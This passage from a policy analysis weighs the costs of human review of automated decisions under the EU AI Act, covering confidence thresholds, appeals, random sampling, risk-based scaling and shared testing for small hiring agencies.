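In this example, a confidence threshold halves the cost of correcting an error, but only because the software is wrong more often when its confidence is low. If errors were spread evenly, the same 9,000 reviews would correct 90 errors at €320 each. Even a good threshold can leave out claims worth reviewing. Of the 21,000 claims that nobody reviews, 240 (1.1%) are decided wrongly. If each wrong decision costs €5,000, reviewing one of these claims has an expected gain of about €29, so the office should review them too. The threshold is the best method only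 when a wrong decision costs between €160 and €560. Below that range no review is worth its cost, and above it the office should review every claim.

Before leaving a €5,000 decision unreviewed, the office would need to know that the decision had less than a 0.13% chance of being wrong (€3.20 divided by €2,500). Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 2,340 checked cases with no errors. The clinical AI agents in the *READY or Not* experiment fell far short of that precision, since their stated confidence was only a modest guide to which answers were right. For now, thresholds suit decisions with moderate losses better than the decisions that are the AI Act's main focus.

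A threshold can also determine what the reviewer sees. The knee-scan team found a range of uncertain outputs in which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. Using the same data, they estimated that hiding the AI's answer in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation, found that withholding predictions helped when people were better at the task than the AI, but showing them all worked better when the AI was stronger. Hiding answers also slows review, since clinicians took an average of 14 seconds per scan without the AI and 9.4 seconds with it.

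Review on appeal has the lowest cost per corrected error because the people affected choose which decisions get reviewed, and they know facts about their own cases that the software lacks. The true cost would be higher than in the table, since a proper appeal takes longer than six minutes. A reviewer who has the claimant's explanation might also correct more than half of the errors. But 540 of the 600 people with a wrong decision never appeal. Green observes that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask for a review, and that those who do may wait a long time while the harm continues. An applicant whom the CV tool ranks 150th usually has no idea that anything went wrong.

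The methods work better together. The office could review every refusal above a certain amount, use a threshold for smaller ones, and take appeals from anyone. It could also check a small random sample of the remaining decisions to estimate how many errors nobody had appealed. If the office estimated 600 wrong refusals a year from the sample and appeals had uncovered 30, it would know not to treat a low number of complaints as evidence of accuracy.

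### Objections to scaling by risk

A firm has to know p, L and d before it can use the rule, and the cost of finding them is fixed. Suppose a risk assessment costs €10,000 and lets a firm review 20% of its outputs instead of all of them. That saves €2.56 per decision, so the assessment pays for itself after about 3,900 decisions. The recruitment agency, with 2,000 applicants a year, would need almost two years to recover the cost, and by then the vendor may have changed the software. The staffing group, with 2 million applicants a year, would need less than a day. Scaling by risk therefore favours large firms unless someone else does the assessment.

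For some products, p may be impossible to measure. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that error rates made sense for software built for one task, such as deciding whether two faces match, because its makers had defined a right answer in advance. A general-purpose model that summarises a witness statement can get every fact right and still mislead by leaving something out. This is a serious problem for CV summaries, but less so for a tool that shortlists or rejects candidates, because researchers can compare its choices with those of a panel of experienced recruiters, even if the panel sometimes disagrees.

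Legal categories are also coarse. Hiring for a one-day warehouse shift and hiring for a permanent job both fall under Annex III, although a wrong rejection might cost one applicant €100 and the other a year's salary. Finer categories would fit the harm better but would cost more to apply and give firms more boundaries to exploit. Under Article 6(3), the provider first judges whether its own system is high-risk and documents that judgement. A vendor could present a ranking tool as preparation for a recruiter's assessment, or split it into several modules that each look procedural. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules, but only if they detect the misclassification. Regulators can also correct categories that prove too strict, as the FDA did when it moved established devices to lower classes, but they need evidence from years of use.

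Small harms can add up to a large one. If the letter-routing software handles 10 million letters a year, it misdirects 50,000 and causes €1 million of harm. Reviewing every letter would cost €32 million and prevent half of that harm, so it is not justified under the rule. But a €100,000 redesign that halved the error rate would prevent €500,000 of harm a year and be well worth the money. High volume is a reason to test and improve a system, even when it is no reason to review individual cases. Sampling also matters because the errors may fall mainly on one group, such as people whose letters are in a foreign language, and may affect the same person repeatedly.

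A last difficulty is that the firm usually supplies the estimates. It bears little of the loss, L, and can reduce its reviews by choosing a low estimate of it. A regulator could limit this by publishing standard values of L for common uses, as transport ministries do for lost time when they appraise roads. Firms would then argue about the error rate, which an auditor can test.

### What a small firm still pays

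Scaling oversight by risk lowers the review rate, which helps a small firm in a high-risk use very little because most of its cost is fixed. Sharing the fixed work helps such a firm more because it lowers the fixed cost. The next table extends the earlier worked example, in which each firm has a fixed cost of €50,000 a year, and assumes that shared tools and standards could reduce that cost to €5,000.

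| Arrangement | Agency, per year | Group, per year | Ratio per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, own procedures | €56,400 | €6,450,000 | 9 to 1 |
| 20% review, own procedures | €51,280 | €1,330,000 | 39 to 1 |
| Full review, shared procedures | €11,400 | €6,405,000 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 20% review, shared procedures | €6,280 | €1,285,000 | 4.9 to 1 |

Scaling oversight by risk without sharing saves the agency 9% and the group 79%, so the gap between them widens. Sharing without scaling saves the agency 80% and the group less than 1%. The agency is best off with both, at €3.14 per decision. The ratio between their costs is then wider than with sharing alone, but whether the agency can stay in business depends on its own costs.

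The cost of testing is the easiest to share. Checking the 2,340 cases needed to justify leaving a serious decision unreviewed would cost about €7,500 at €3.20 each, more than the agency spends on reading every CV for a year. If the vendor's 200 customers split the cost, each would pay less than €40. The vendor could run the test and recommend a review rate for each use. Because the vendor has a reason to recommend a low rate, a public body could repeat the test. The result would hold for a particular agency only if its applicants resembled those in the test.

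Pooling review results would help detect rare faults that appear later. If each of the 200 agencies reviews 5% of its applicants, together they read 20,000 CVs a year and would come across about 20 cases of an error that occurs once in 1,000 CVs. A single agency would probably miss such an error. The vendor could spot the pattern and warn all the agencies. Each agency would pay €320 a year for its share of the reading, but the agencies would have to record reviews in the same way and remove applicants' personal details before sharing the results.

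Standards could supply what the agency now has to work out for itself. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current research on automation bias, so that a firm could comply without studying the subject itself. A standard for hiring tools might, for example, require the consultant to assess a CV before she sees its score, and include a few CVs with known errors to check that she is paying attention. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing overseers at work only where the checklist gives no clear answer. That would spare most small deployers the expensive test, provided the checklist covers things that affect d, such as the time allowed per case.

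Ready-made software is a less certain source of savings. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools that monitor AI systems, keep audit records or automatically block an update that fails a safety check. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them under realistic conditions. Such tools could reduce the agency's record-keeping, but nobody has shown by how much, and they would not replace the consultant.

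Lawmakers could combine these measures with the concessions based on size, using risk to decide which decisions need a person and giving smaller organizations the tests, templates and training free of charge. Applicants to small and large agencies would then have the same protection, while the public or the vendors would bear much of the small agencies' fixed cost.
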